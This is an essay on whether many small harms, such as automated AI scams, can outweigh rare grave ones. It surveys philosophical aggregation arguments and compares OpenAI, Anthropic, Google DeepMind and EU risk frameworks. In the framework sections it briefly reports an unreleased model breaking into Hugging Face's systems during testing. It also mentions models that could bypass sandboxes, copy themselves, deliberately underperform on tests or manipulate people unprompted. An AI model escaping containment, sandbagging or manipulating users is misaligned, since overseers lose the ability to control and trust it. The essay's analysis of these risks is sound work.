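Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject one of the steps or give up transitivity. Rejecting the first step means holding that one death is worse than any number of lesser injuries. Norcross replied that one death would then be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Giving up transitivity would let "worse than" run in a circle. In Norcross's example, a trolley driver must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. Each choice would be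 worse than one of the others, so no choice would be right. Norcross noted that this would let consequentialists allow for moral dilemmas, but that most of them do not believe in such dilemmas. He kept transitivity because he found it far more plausible than the claim that headaches can never outweigh a death, and the arguments against transitivity did not convince him.

The argument shows that some number of headaches is large enough, but not that so many could occur. Ten billion is more than the number of people on Earth, and if each step took 1,000 cases instead of 100, the total would be a million billion. A $600 theft is worse than a headache, so fewer thefts would outweigh a death, but an analyst cannot tell from the spectrum argument whether the number of thefts needed is 16,700 or 16 million.

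### Small risks that people already take

The dollar value of a life comes from the trade-offs people make between money and small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, compared headaches with deaths. If five million people each take a one-in-a-million risk of dying, about five of them will die, which is worse than one death. Yet most people would take that risk to get rid of a day-long headache, for instance by driving to a pharmacy. If all five million are right to make that trade, their headaches together are worse than the risks, and therefore worse than one death.

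Governments make similar choices. Norcross thought a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would almost certainly save many American lives each year, but few people believe the government has a duty to impose one. *Headaches* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives the example of coal miners, some of whom die so that everyone else can have electricity.

One objection is that drivers choose the risk and benefit from the speed. Norcross answered that the victims include children, pedestrians and people who die from exhaust fumes. Another objection is that a speed limit lets people die but does not kill them. Norcross responded with an example of a man who passes a drowning baby while hurrying to deliver a headache cure to a whole town. Leaving the baby to drown seems about as wrong as killing someone to cure the headaches, so the difference between killing and letting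 die cannot explain why people accept the speed limit.

Still, most people both benefit from fast roads and are endangered by them, which may be why they accept the danger. The same reasoning applies to harms A and D if all 340 million people in the United States are equally exposed to both. Each person has about a 1 in 170 chance of losing $600 to harm A in a given year, an average loss of $3.50. Their chance of dying in harm D is 1 in 34 million, which is worth 29 cents at $10 million a life. A self-interested person would want the government to stop the scams first.

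Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, posed an extreme version of the question in *Torture vs. Dust Specks* (2007). He asked whether it is worse to torture one person for 50 years or to put a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye of each of 3^^^3 people, a number equal to an exponential tower of 3s about 7.6 trillion levels high. Yudkowsky thinks the specks are worse, as does the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (2026).

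The blogger's follow-up post, *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*, quotes an argument by Elliott Thornley that treats the choice as one about risk. Each person could either get a speck for certain or face a tiny chance of torture, and if the chance is small enough, the risk is the better option. Critics can reply that someone will still be tortured, and that the low odds beforehand don't weaken that person's complaint.

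### "Worse for whom?"

The best-known example used against aggregation comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), quoted in *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006). Equipment in a television station has fallen on a worker named Jones, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. The match has an hour left, and his injury will not get worse if the rescuers wait. Scanlon thought they should free Jones at once, however many people are watching.

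Scanlon's reason comes from contractualism, his theory of right and wrong, which *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (Scanlon, 2025) describes as a set of standards that people can justify to one another. No single viewer could tell Jones that missing 15 minutes of football is a reason to leave him in agony. A million viewers do not have a better reason, because each would still miss only 15 minutes.

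Bertram doubted that most people would rescue Jones immediately. The philosopher Derek Parfit had a more substantial objection to cases like this one. He thought they might show only that people who are badly off should come first, not that small benefits never add up. If the viewers were also in constant pain and the match were their only relief, the case for interrupting it would look much weaker.

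Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, went further and denied that numbers matter even when everyone stands to lose the same thing. Six people will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance, and he would do the same if there were 50 people on the other side. He thinks that if David is told five deaths are worse than one, David may fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose one life, as David would, and nobody would lose five. "Suffering is not additive in this way," Taurek wrote.

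Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, pointed out that Taurek's reasoning also affects choices between two people. Taurek believed that a man may save his own arm instead of a stranger's life, and that if the man has no duty to save the life, neither does a bystander who could save one or the other. Parfit rejected the claim about the bystander because the man's permission to favor himself does not extend to a bystander choosing between strangers.

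Taurek's argument is also weaker for public bodies. He imagined a Coast Guard captain who can evacuate a crowd at one end of an island or a handful of people at the other, and accepted that the captain may have a duty to sail to the crowd. The ship belongs to all the citizens, so the captain should follow a policy that they could all agree to. People who do not know which end of the island they will be on have a better chance of rescue if the ship goes to the larger group. A police force or regulator is in much the same position.

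### Counting only the harms that are close enough

Many philosophers would save a large group from paralysis rather than one person from death, but would not let one person die to prevent headaches, no matter how many. *Limited aggregation* is an attempt to justify both judgments by counting a smaller harm only if it is serious enough to be "relevant" to the larger one. Scanlon used that word, and Frances Kamm defends a similar principle. She thinks that if a rescuer can save only one of two dying people, it should make no difference that saving one of them would also cure a third person's sore throat.

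Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned the idea into a rule that he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims:

1. Give each person a claim whose strength depends on how much help would improve their life and how badly off they would be without it.
2. Discard any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
3. Add up the remaining claims, weighted by strength, and help the group with the larger total.

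Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, gave a test for deciding which claims are too weak to count against a graver one. Suppose a person could either avoid the smaller harm or save a stranger from the larger one. If they may reasonably put themselves first, a claim to avoid the smaller harm counts against a claim to avoid the larger. People may save themselves from paralysis instead of saving a stranger's life, but they may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

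In an online survey of 532 people that Voorhoeve cites, 64% thought enough cases of paralysis could outweigh one death but headaches never could. Another 31% thought neither could, and 4% thought both could. Most participants were philosophers or philosophy students, and people interested in the question were probably more likely to answer, so the survey is weak evidence of what the public thinks. In 1990, officials in Oregon ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness for Medicaid, the government health program for poor people. The public was outraged that capping teeth ranked above treating life-threatening appendicitis.

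The main difficulty is that the rule can make a choice depend on an option that nobody takes. Suppose an agency can fund either a program that prevents a million scams or one that prevents 10,000 cases of serious sexual abuse with AI-made images. Assume that a $600 scam loss is relevant to the abuse but not to a death, and that the abuse is relevant to a death. If a million such losses together outweigh the abuse cases, the agency chooses the scam program. If someone then proposes a third program that would prevent one death, the scam victims' claims no longer count, and the agency switches to preventing the abuse, even if it never funds the third program.

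Voorhoeve answered that ordinary morality sometimes works this way. Someone may decline to give a refugee their spare room. But if they have promised the room to a friend, they may not turn the friend away just to live alone, though they may take in the refugee instead. The promise therefore changes what they ought to do even if they do not keep it. *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* (Privitera, 2017) argues that Voorhoeve has not solved the problems caused by circular choices.

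A case in Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017) is harder to explain away. A lifeboat is heading to save 100 people from a mild impairment rather than ten people from a severe one. The crew then learns that one of the 100 is dying. If relevance depends on the gravest harm at stake, the mild impairments no longer count, and the ten severe ones outweigh the one death. Under this rule, the crew must turn the boat around because the people it was about to rescue need help more than it thought. Tomlin tested several other versions of the rule, and each had a similar flaw. Mann's *The relevance view* defends limited aggregation against Tomlin.

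The ranking of harms A and D depends mainly on whether people's claims are based on risks or outcomes. If the attack in harm D happens, people die, and a $600 loss is probably too small to count against a death, so harm D ranks first. Before anyone knows who will be hurt, however, each person faces a 1 in 34 million chance of dying, and people routinely accept larger risks than that to save money. Judged by risk, the scam victims' claims do count, and harm A ranks first. Giving priority to any chance of death would put harm D first on either basis, but it would also make a one-in-a-billion reduction in one person's risk of death matter more than stopping every scam.

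### Feelings about very large numbers

These thought experiments rely on people's reactions to numbers that nobody can picture. In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, Yudkowsky argues that such reactions are unreliable because of *scope insensitivity*, the tendency for concern to grow much more slowly than the problem does. He cites research in which people would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one, and would pay the same amount to save 50,000 lives as to save 5,000. In an Israeli study, people gave far more to help one sick child than to help a group of eight that included the child, although the total cost of treatment was the same.

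The last result seems to be a mistake, because a child's life matters no less when seven others are also in danger. The feeling that headaches can never outweigh a death may come from the same failure to grasp large numbers. But the spectrum argument also relies on intuitions about millions of injuries, so scope insensitivity casts doubt on its steps too. This bias could lead people to underrate both the two million victims of harm A and the 100,000 deaths in harm D. The evidence supports multiplying the harm to each person by the number of people before consulting one's feelings, but it does not settle whether a death and a headache can be added together.

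### Harm that nobody can feel

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a thousand torturers who each have one victim attached to a machine. Each torturer turns a dial a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes, but by the end the pain is severe. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the dial once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody on its own.

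Norcross discusses a related puzzle by Warren Quinn, in which a man receives $10,000 each time he turns up an electric current by an amount too small to feel. After 1,000 steps, he would give back all the money to be free of the pain. Norcross doubts that every step could be harmless. The man goes from not screaming to screaming, so some of the steps must have made a difference.

Suppose each of the 100 gangs in harm A steals $6 from all two million victims, instead of $600 from 20,000 of them. Each victim still loses $600 and the total is still $1.2 billion. But there are now 200 million thefts, each too small for most people to notice. An analyst who judged each theft separately would find nothing serious, so the right measure of a person's claim is their total loss from all the gangs.

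Adding up each person's losses does not help when every person's total is small. If a criminal used AI to add a false 50-cent charge to 20 million phone bills every month, each customer would lose $6 a year and the criminal would take $120 million. On the dollar scale, this is slightly worse than harm D. Under limited aggregation, it would count for nothing against a single death, and an offender who knew that could keep each charge small on purpose. This kind of evasion does not arise when harm spreads by accident. Supporters of limited aggregation can still want the police to pursue the thief, because the rule limits which victims' claims count only when resources are too scarce to help everyone.

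### A $600 loss is not mild for everyone

The philosophers' cases usually assume that everyone with a minor harm suffers equally. Voorhoeve drops that assumption when he discusses common colds, a few of which turn into life-threatening lung infections. In a large enough population, treating colds prevents some grave illnesses, and those can be weighed against a death even if the ordinary colds cannot.

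The same is true of harm A. In the Federal Reserve's 2023 survey of household finances, 13% of American adults said they could not pay an unexpected $400 bill by any means. If the victims are typical, about 260,000 of them could not pay such a bill. For some, losing $600 could mean missing the rent or going without medicine. Automation may increase the number of such victims, since it makes poorer people worth targeting.

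Surveys show that fraud can do grave damage, but they don't show how often a $600 loss does. The FINRA Foundation, an American investor-education charity, surveyed about 600 fraud victims for a 2015 report. Thirty-five percent reported serious depression, about twice the share who reported depression in the Police Foundation's survey, and 9% said the fraud had led them to declare bankruptcy. Both samples included people who had lost far more than $600, and badly hurt victims may have been more willing to answer.

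If 1% of the victims in harm A suffered a loss as grave as losing their home, that would be 20,000 people, or 2,000 for each expected death in harm D. Many people who deny that any number of headaches could outweigh a death would accept that these losses outweigh the deaths in harm D. If the share were 1 in 10,000, there would be only 200 such victims, or 20 for each expected death, and harm D might well rank first. The ranking under limited aggregation therefore depends on the share of victims who suffer grave losses, which nobody has measured and which can barely be inferred from the average loss.

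Fraud can also lead to suicide, and those deaths can be compared directly with deaths from an attack. If one victim in 200,000 died by suicide because of the fraud, harm A would cause ten deaths a year, the same as the expected toll of harm D. At the ordinary American suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000 people a year, about 280 of the two million victims would die by suicide anyway. A survey of a few hundred people could not detect ten more deaths. Researchers would have to match fraud reports with death records, and even then an increase of under 4% would be hard to tell from chance.

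## What current AI risk frameworks count and leave out

AI developers have to decide whether many small harms can matter as much as one grave harm. The largest developers publish *frontier safety frameworks*, which name the model abilities the company considers most dangerous, the tests it runs for them and the safeguards it requires before release. Harms outside the framework fall under the company's ordinary rules for users. The European Union's definition of the gravest AI risks gives more weight to how many people a model reaches than these frameworks do.

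Current AI risk frameworks differ on how severe a harm must be to count, whether it must come from one incident, whether the number of victims matters, and whether it matters that AI makes an existing crime cheaper to commit.

### Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. If the economic threshold is $200 billion, harm A, the automated scams, would have to grow about 167 times to qualify. Even all American fraud might fall short, since the FTC's highest estimate for 2024 was $195.9 billion. Harm C, the fault in a widely used AI model, would cost $20 billion, a tenth of the threshold. Only harm D, the mass-casualty attack, clearly meets the definition.

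California's SB 53 requires the damage to come from a single incident, but OpenAI does not say whether it must. An analyst could therefore add up a year of losses, but the total is rarely large enough for this to matter.

A capability must also create a risk that meets five criteria before OpenAI tracks it closely:

1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a way for the capability to cause severe harm.
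2. **Measurable.** Tests can show how close a model is to having the capability.
3. **Severe.** The harm could reach the bar.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could cause the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at the same scale, at the same cost or with the same kind of attacker.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it.

Harm A does fairly well on the first, second and fourth criteria. The phishing trials measured something close to the relevant ability, and a scam call that costs $0.10 instead of $5 is net new in terms of cost. Harm A fails on severity, and probably on the fifth criterion too, because the losses build up over a year and banks can refund some of them.

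The 2021 baseline counts harm that a company could otherwise dismiss because its rivals sell similar models. Suppose that five companies sell models that write equally good scam messages. Removing any one model would prevent almost no fraud, because scammers would switch to another, so each company could truthfully say that its own model adds almost nothing. Under the 2021 baseline, all five models count as adding to the harm. OpenAI partly gives up this advantage elsewhere in the framework, where it reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

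### Where volume already counts

OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. In each, a model reaches the *High* threshold if it significantly amplifies an existing route to severe harm, and the *Critical* threshold if it opens an unprecedented new route.

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Its concern is a greater volume of existing cyberattacks.

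This is hard to reconcile with the $200 billion bar for severe harm. Ransomware gangs collected $813 million in 2024, according to Chainalysis. If victims spent another four times that amount on recovery, as the estimates by Murray and colleagues suggest, the total was about $4 billion, one-fiftieth of the bar. OpenAI also worries that a model good at hacking could escape the company's own controls, which may explain the lower threshold. But a model that made fraud fifty times as common would reach no threshold, because OpenAI has none for deception.

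Crossing a threshold can delay a company's work and require a lot of computing power. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had Critical cyber abilities. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. By August 18, when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it had also paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

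Astra was one reason for these measures, and another was that a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI is now rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), though the September rating still used the 2025 threshold.

### A second, lower bar

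In May 2026, OpenAI published another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and Europe (OpenAI, 2026). It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. These figures come from SB 53, so OpenAI now uses two dollar thresholds, one about 200 times the other.

Harm C easily passes the lower bar but fits none of OpenAI's four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control includes a model doing on its own what would be theft if a person did it. If a model ran the scams in harm A without human direction, they would fall under that category, although each theft would be far below $1 billion.

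OpenAI describes tiers of increasingly dangerous ability for three of the categories, but not for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers to monitor how people use a model after release. It gives influence operations and election interference as examples of manipulation, but not fraud.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no numerical bar for "catastrophic risk", which it uses to mean the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. Anthropic covers legal definitions, such as SB 53's, in separate documents. The policy comes closest to a measure in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. The official COVID-19 death count is over seven million, about 70 times the toll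 of harm D.

A separate threshold covers models that help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so harm D would probably count if the attackers used such a weapon. Other thresholds cover AI systems that could sabotage the organizations relying on them, and AI that automates research. Fraud, manipulation and cyberattacks have no threshold of their own.

Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models do not make users significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It does use cost in one threshold, under which research counts as automated if its models could replace all its research staff for within a factor of five of what the staff cost. It has not set a similar threshold for the cost of committing a crime, and it refers readers to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts for concerns other than catastrophe.

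Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is the only one of the three companies' voluntary frameworks with a threshold for manipulation. The current version, 3.1, dates from April 17, 2026, according to frontierrisk's newsletter post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The framework sets *critical capability levels*, the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards.

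The manipulation level, added in September 2025, covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours in identified high stakes contexts" (quoted in iTnews, *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*). SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025) paraphrased this as influencing people "at scale", but the definition sets no number of people. A model that could talk one finance minister into a disastrous decision might meet it. A model that talked two million people out of $600 each might or might not, depending on whether DeepMind considers household finance a high-stakes context.

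Version 3.0 also described the harm as "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" refers to uplift and "expected" to probability multiplied by damage, so this is the closest any of the three companies comes to describing the uplift in expected annual harm. But the definition of the level gave no figure for severe scale, so readers can't tell whether $1.2 billion of small losses would qualify.

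DeepMind still calls its manipulation level exploratory, and OpenAI describes its own approach the same way, but DeepMind has begun testing models for the ability to manipulate. In Google DeepMind's (2026) design, researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign each person to a comparison group without AI, a model explicitly told to steer people, or a model not explicitly told to. Afterward they measure how far attitudes and behavior changed. The results show how often a model manipulates people unprompted, roughly the case of a faulty system, and how well it does so when asked, roughly the case of a criminal user.

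### Weighing one request at a time

Anthropic also has to weigh severity against scale in single conversations. In January 2026 it published a constitution that it uses in training its Claude models. When a request might lead to harm, Claude is supposed to consider how likely the harm is, how severe and reversible it would be, how many people it would affect, and how much the answer adds to what is freely available. These factors are close to those used to estimate expected harm and uplift, but Anthropic asks Claude to use judgment rather than calculate.

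Because many people send similar requests, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly have sent a message and to choose the best policy for all of them. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. It can help with others even if most senders mean harm, because the answer could do little harm.

An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose one sender in a million wants to carry out harm D, and the answer raises the chance of success by 1 in 10,000. At $10 million a life, the attack would do $1 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $100 million for each such sender, or $100 averaged over all requests. If instead one sender in 100 is a scammer, and the answer lets each scammer take another $600, the average harm is $6 a request. For always answering to do more good than harm, the average benefit per request would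 have to exceed $100 in the first case but only $6 in the second.

In its constitution, Anthropic also notes that every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so copies tend to make the same mistake and the effects compound. The constitution contains a few prohibitions that apply whatever the expected benefits. Several concern mass casualties or attacks on critical infrastructure, but another forbids sexual material involving children, which is grave even when it is a single image.

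### Reach in European law

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk partly by reach. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the developer to the companies that build on the model and their customers.

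The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk because of how many people use it. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once developers have made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU, which is also the number of firms in harm C.

Harm A fits less easily. The gangs that cause it can use small, cheap models, so a developer could argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced ones.

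The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, though following it does not conclusively prove compliance. Appendix 1 restates the act's definition of systemic risk as three essential characteristics and adds six that contribute to such a risk. The answers for the three illustrative harms are judgments.

| Contributing characteristic | A. Scams | C. Fault in a model | D. Mass-casualty attack |
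|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with the model's abilities | Somewhat | No | Yes |
| Grows with the model's reach | Somewhat | Yes | No |
| Can strike faster than safeguards can respond | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can set off other systemic risks | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| Is hard or impossible to reverse | For some victims | Mostly no | Yes |
| A few actors or events can do disproportionate harm | Somewhat | Yes | Yes |

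The six items on the list are not numerical, so the list cannot rank harms, but it includes speed and concentration, which expected annual harm omits. A steady flow of thefts can therefore look less systemic under this list than a single fault with a third of the expected cost.

Developers who sign the Code must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, starting from the kinds of harm the act lists. These could include Harm C, but only if a developer identified it as systemic.

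The Code describes harmful manipulation as distorting the behavior or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through means that include deception and personalized targeting. Harm A involves deceiving a large population. The targets of harm B, the executive impersonations, may be senior enough to count as high-stakes decision-makers. OpenAI's version for its legal framework refers to public opinion and democratic processes instead of these targets.

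The next table applies the documents to all four harms.

| Framework | A. Scams | B. Executive impersonation | C. Fault in a model | D. Mass-casualty attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness | No | No | No | Yes, if chemical, biological or cyber |
| OpenAI, Governance | Perhaps, if the model acts alone | No | No category, though above the bar | Yes, if CBRN or cyber |
| Anthropic | No | No | No | Yes, if chemical or biological |
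| Google DeepMind | Perhaps, as manipulation | Perhaps, as manipulation | No | Yes, if CBRN or cyber |
| EU *Code of Practice* | Perhaps, as manipulation | Perhaps, as manipulation | Only if the developer identifies it | Yes, if CBRN or cyber |

By expected annual harm, the order was A, B, C, D. The frameworks come close to reversing it.

### Two lists that include everyday crime

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers a wider range of harms. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, as well as cyberattacks and weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems, a category that covers harm C. Systemic risks are the effects of widespread use on jobs and human autonomy, which is not what the term means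 in EU law.

Bengio and colleagues do not rank these risks. They describe AI-assisted scams and abusive images as well documented, but find little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. For biological weapons, there are tests of what models can do, but no mass-casualty attack to check the results against. Requiring good evidence would therefore make it hard to rank either the widespread harms or the severe ones.

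In 2020 Matthew Caldwell and colleagues at University College London did attempt a ranking in *AI-enabled future crime*, based on a two-day workshop with 31 people from universities, government, police and industry. The participants compared 20 possible crimes on the harm they would do, the criminal's gain, how achievable they were and how hard they would be to stop. They ranked fake audio and video of real people as the greatest concern. The top group of six also included tailored phishing, large-scale blackmail and driverless vehicles used as weapons. Small robots that enter homes through letterboxes ranked low, partly because a simple cage can stop them.

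Arup's loss came less than four years later, which supports the participants' first choice, but one correct prediction is little evidence for the other 19. The developers' thresholds also leave out the participants' last criterion, how easily a harm can be stopped. Two harms of equal size deserve different treatment if a letterbox cage would stop one of them, and a severity threshold doesn't account for that.

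### Critics of the thresholds

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion. When the company dropped persuasion in April 2025, it said that such risks did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It said it would rely on its rules for users, including a ban on political campaigning, and on investigating misuse. In Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Fortune, 2025), Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, argued that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to individuals such as children, and to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies downgrading risks just as their models approach them.

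Radsch's objection is about how badly one person can suffer, so no threshold based on totals can answer it. OpenAI's published figures suggest that even the total may not be negligible. In a given week, about 1.2 million ChatGPT users had conversations with signs of suicidal planning. If bad answers caused one additional death a year for every 500 of those users, 2,400 people would die each year, which is within the range OpenAI calls severe. Nobody has measured that rate. It could be far lower, and good answers may save more people than bad ones harm. But even if someone did measure it, OpenAI would still have no threshold for this harm, because it tracks what a model is able to do, and these deaths would come from the model's mistakes.

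One safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that it was reasonable to leave persuasion to the terms of service, partly because it is hard to test before release. DeepMind's trials weaken the argument about testing. A better defense is that developers control only part of the harm. If AI adds a tenth of the losses in harm A, all developers together could prevent at most $120 million a year by withholding their models, while banks and phone companies can act against the whole $1.2 billion.

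Usage policies let a developer close the account of a gang it catches, but a request for a polite message about an unpaid toll looks like ordinary business, and a gang that loses its account can switch to a downloadable model that nobody monitors. The companies also do not say how much total misuse would make them withdraw a model. OpenAI halted work on Astra because of test results, but it has no comparable commitment for a model whose users steal $1.2 billion in small amounts.

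*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, argues separately that requiring all five criteria at once protects only against dangers that someone has already described in detail. The 2023 version of the framework treated "unknown unknowns" as their own category. Requiring all five also makes it easier to miss a dangerous capability. If assessors have a 90% chance of recognizing that such a capability meets each criterion, and their errors are independent, they will recognize that it meets all five only 59% of the time. The figure would be higher if errors tended to occur together.

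OpenAI keeps a second list of "research categories" for risks that do not yet meet the criteria, such as models that copy themselves or deliberately underperform on tests. It promises to review both lists periodically, but persuasion is on neither. thezvi accepts that harms people can correct after they start are good candidates for exclusion, but doubts that persuasion will stay correctable, since people whom a model has persuaded may not want to undo the effect. Some victims of investment fraud similarly keep sending money after their bank has warned them.

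The Hugging Face break-in is mixed evidence on unforeseen dangers. OpenAI had foreseen the general problem, writing in 2025 that a model with strong cyber abilities might bypass its *sandboxes*, the closed environments meant to contain a model during tests. But it requires its strictest safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and the model that broke into Hugging Face was not. OpenAI has since concluded that it needs a broader approach than its current framework.

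Other criticism concerns probability. The newsletter post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by ailabwatch, points out that the sections on safeguards generally do not say how sure OpenAI must be that they work. The company promises to "sufficiently minimize" a risk without giving a probability. HSE's rule for British industrial sites sets a limit of 50 deaths no more often than once in 5,000 years, while OpenAI's framework gives a number of deaths but no frequency. A reader cannot tell whether a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of harm D would be acceptable, or how that risk should compare with a guaranteed loss of $1.2 billion.

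Frameworks that cover only "frontier" models can miss harms from less capable ones. Bogen complained that companies use technical definitions of the term to avoid publishing safety tests, and Goldman and Kahn cite GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. The most capable model is probably the right one to examine for harm D, but the cost per victim in harm A depends more on the cheapest model that can hold a convincing conversation. A company can release that model without testing how much it lowers the cost of a scam.

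## Ranking harms and dividing resources

Companies learn about more software flaws than their staff have time to fix, so security teams must constantly rank possible harms. One of their methods, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a cybersecurity group at Carnegie Mellon University. SSVC is a useful starting point because it combines scalability and severity in one label.

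### Two questions about a software flaw

An analyst who uses SSVC asks whether a flaw is *automatable*. According to CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?*, a flaw is automatable if an attacker can reliably automate the first four steps of an attack: finding vulnerable systems, preparing the attack code, delivering it and triggering the flaw. The analyst also judges the *value density* of the vulnerable systems, which is *concentrated* if each system is rich in resources, like a company's main database, and *diffuse* if each holds little, like a home computer. The analyst combines the two answers to rate the flaw's *utility*, which is how much an attacker gains from it compared with the effort.

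| | Diffuse value | Concentrated value |
|---|---|---|
| Not automatable | Laborious | Efficient |
| Automatable | Efficient | Super effective |

CERT/CC designed these labels for software flaws, but they also fit fraud. Harm A, the automated scams, counts as efficient because software does the work but each victim has little to take. Harm B, the executive impersonations, also counts as efficient because each fraud takes effort but the targets are rich. The AI-linked investment frauds in the FBI's figures, with thousands of simultaneous conversations and an average loss of about $145,000, would count as super effective. The labels do not fit harm C, the fault in a widely used model, because it has no attacker, or harm D, the mass-casualty attack, because its attackers do not want money.

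Giving A and B the same label treats reaching many more victims as about equal to taking much more from each one. Their total losses are close here because A has 10,000 times as many victims and B takes about 8,300 times as much from each. But if the impersonations happened 20 times a year instead of 200, B would cost $100 million, a twelfth as much as A, and both would still be labeled efficient.

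CERT/CC's *Utility* calls the label a heuristic and suggests the price of an attack tool on the open market as another possible measure. Some brokers, such as Zerodium, have published what they pay. The prices mostly follow the answers to the same two questions, but they also seem to depend on how many similar tools are for sale and how many of the buyers' targets use the software. CERT/CC leaves those factors out for simplicity.

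The labels are ranked, so "super effective" is worse than "efficient," but they don't specify how much worse. CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* therefore warns against subtracting or dividing the labels.

### How much automation counts

CISA (2022), the US government's cybersecurity agency, adapted SSVC for government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its analysts answer four questions:

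1. Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or has anyone published a way to do so?
2. Is the flaw automatable?
3. Does it give the attacker partial or total control of the software?
4. Is the impact on essential services and public well-being low, medium or high?

Each of the 36 possible combinations of answers leads to one of four decisions. In rising order of urgency, they are Track, Track* (closer monitoring), Attend and Act. The next table shows the decisions for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

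| Control and impact | Not automatable | Automatable |
|---|---|---|
| Partial control, low impact | Track | Attend |
| Partial control, medium impact | Track | Attend |
| Partial control, high impact | Attend | Act |
| Total control, low impact | Track | Attend |
| Total control, medium impact | Attend | Act |
| Total control, high impact | Act | Act |

Automation raises the priority in five of these six rows. Across all 36 combinations, 18 pairs differ only in automation, and automation raises the priority in 8 of them. Changing the impact from low to high raises the priority in 11 of 12 cases. A low-impact flaw never reaches Act, however easily attackers can repeat the attack.

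CISA replaces value density with impact, so it considers what the public loses rather than what the attacker gains. Its definition of impact also takes account of the worst-affected victims. The effect on well-being is "material" if it would probably bankrupt several people, even if most victims lose little. It is "irreversible" if several deaths are likely. That is the highest level, so an attack that kills ten people gets the same label as one that kills 100,000.

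CISA also offers no "unknown" answer. Its analysts choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events, which would not help with harm D because it has none.

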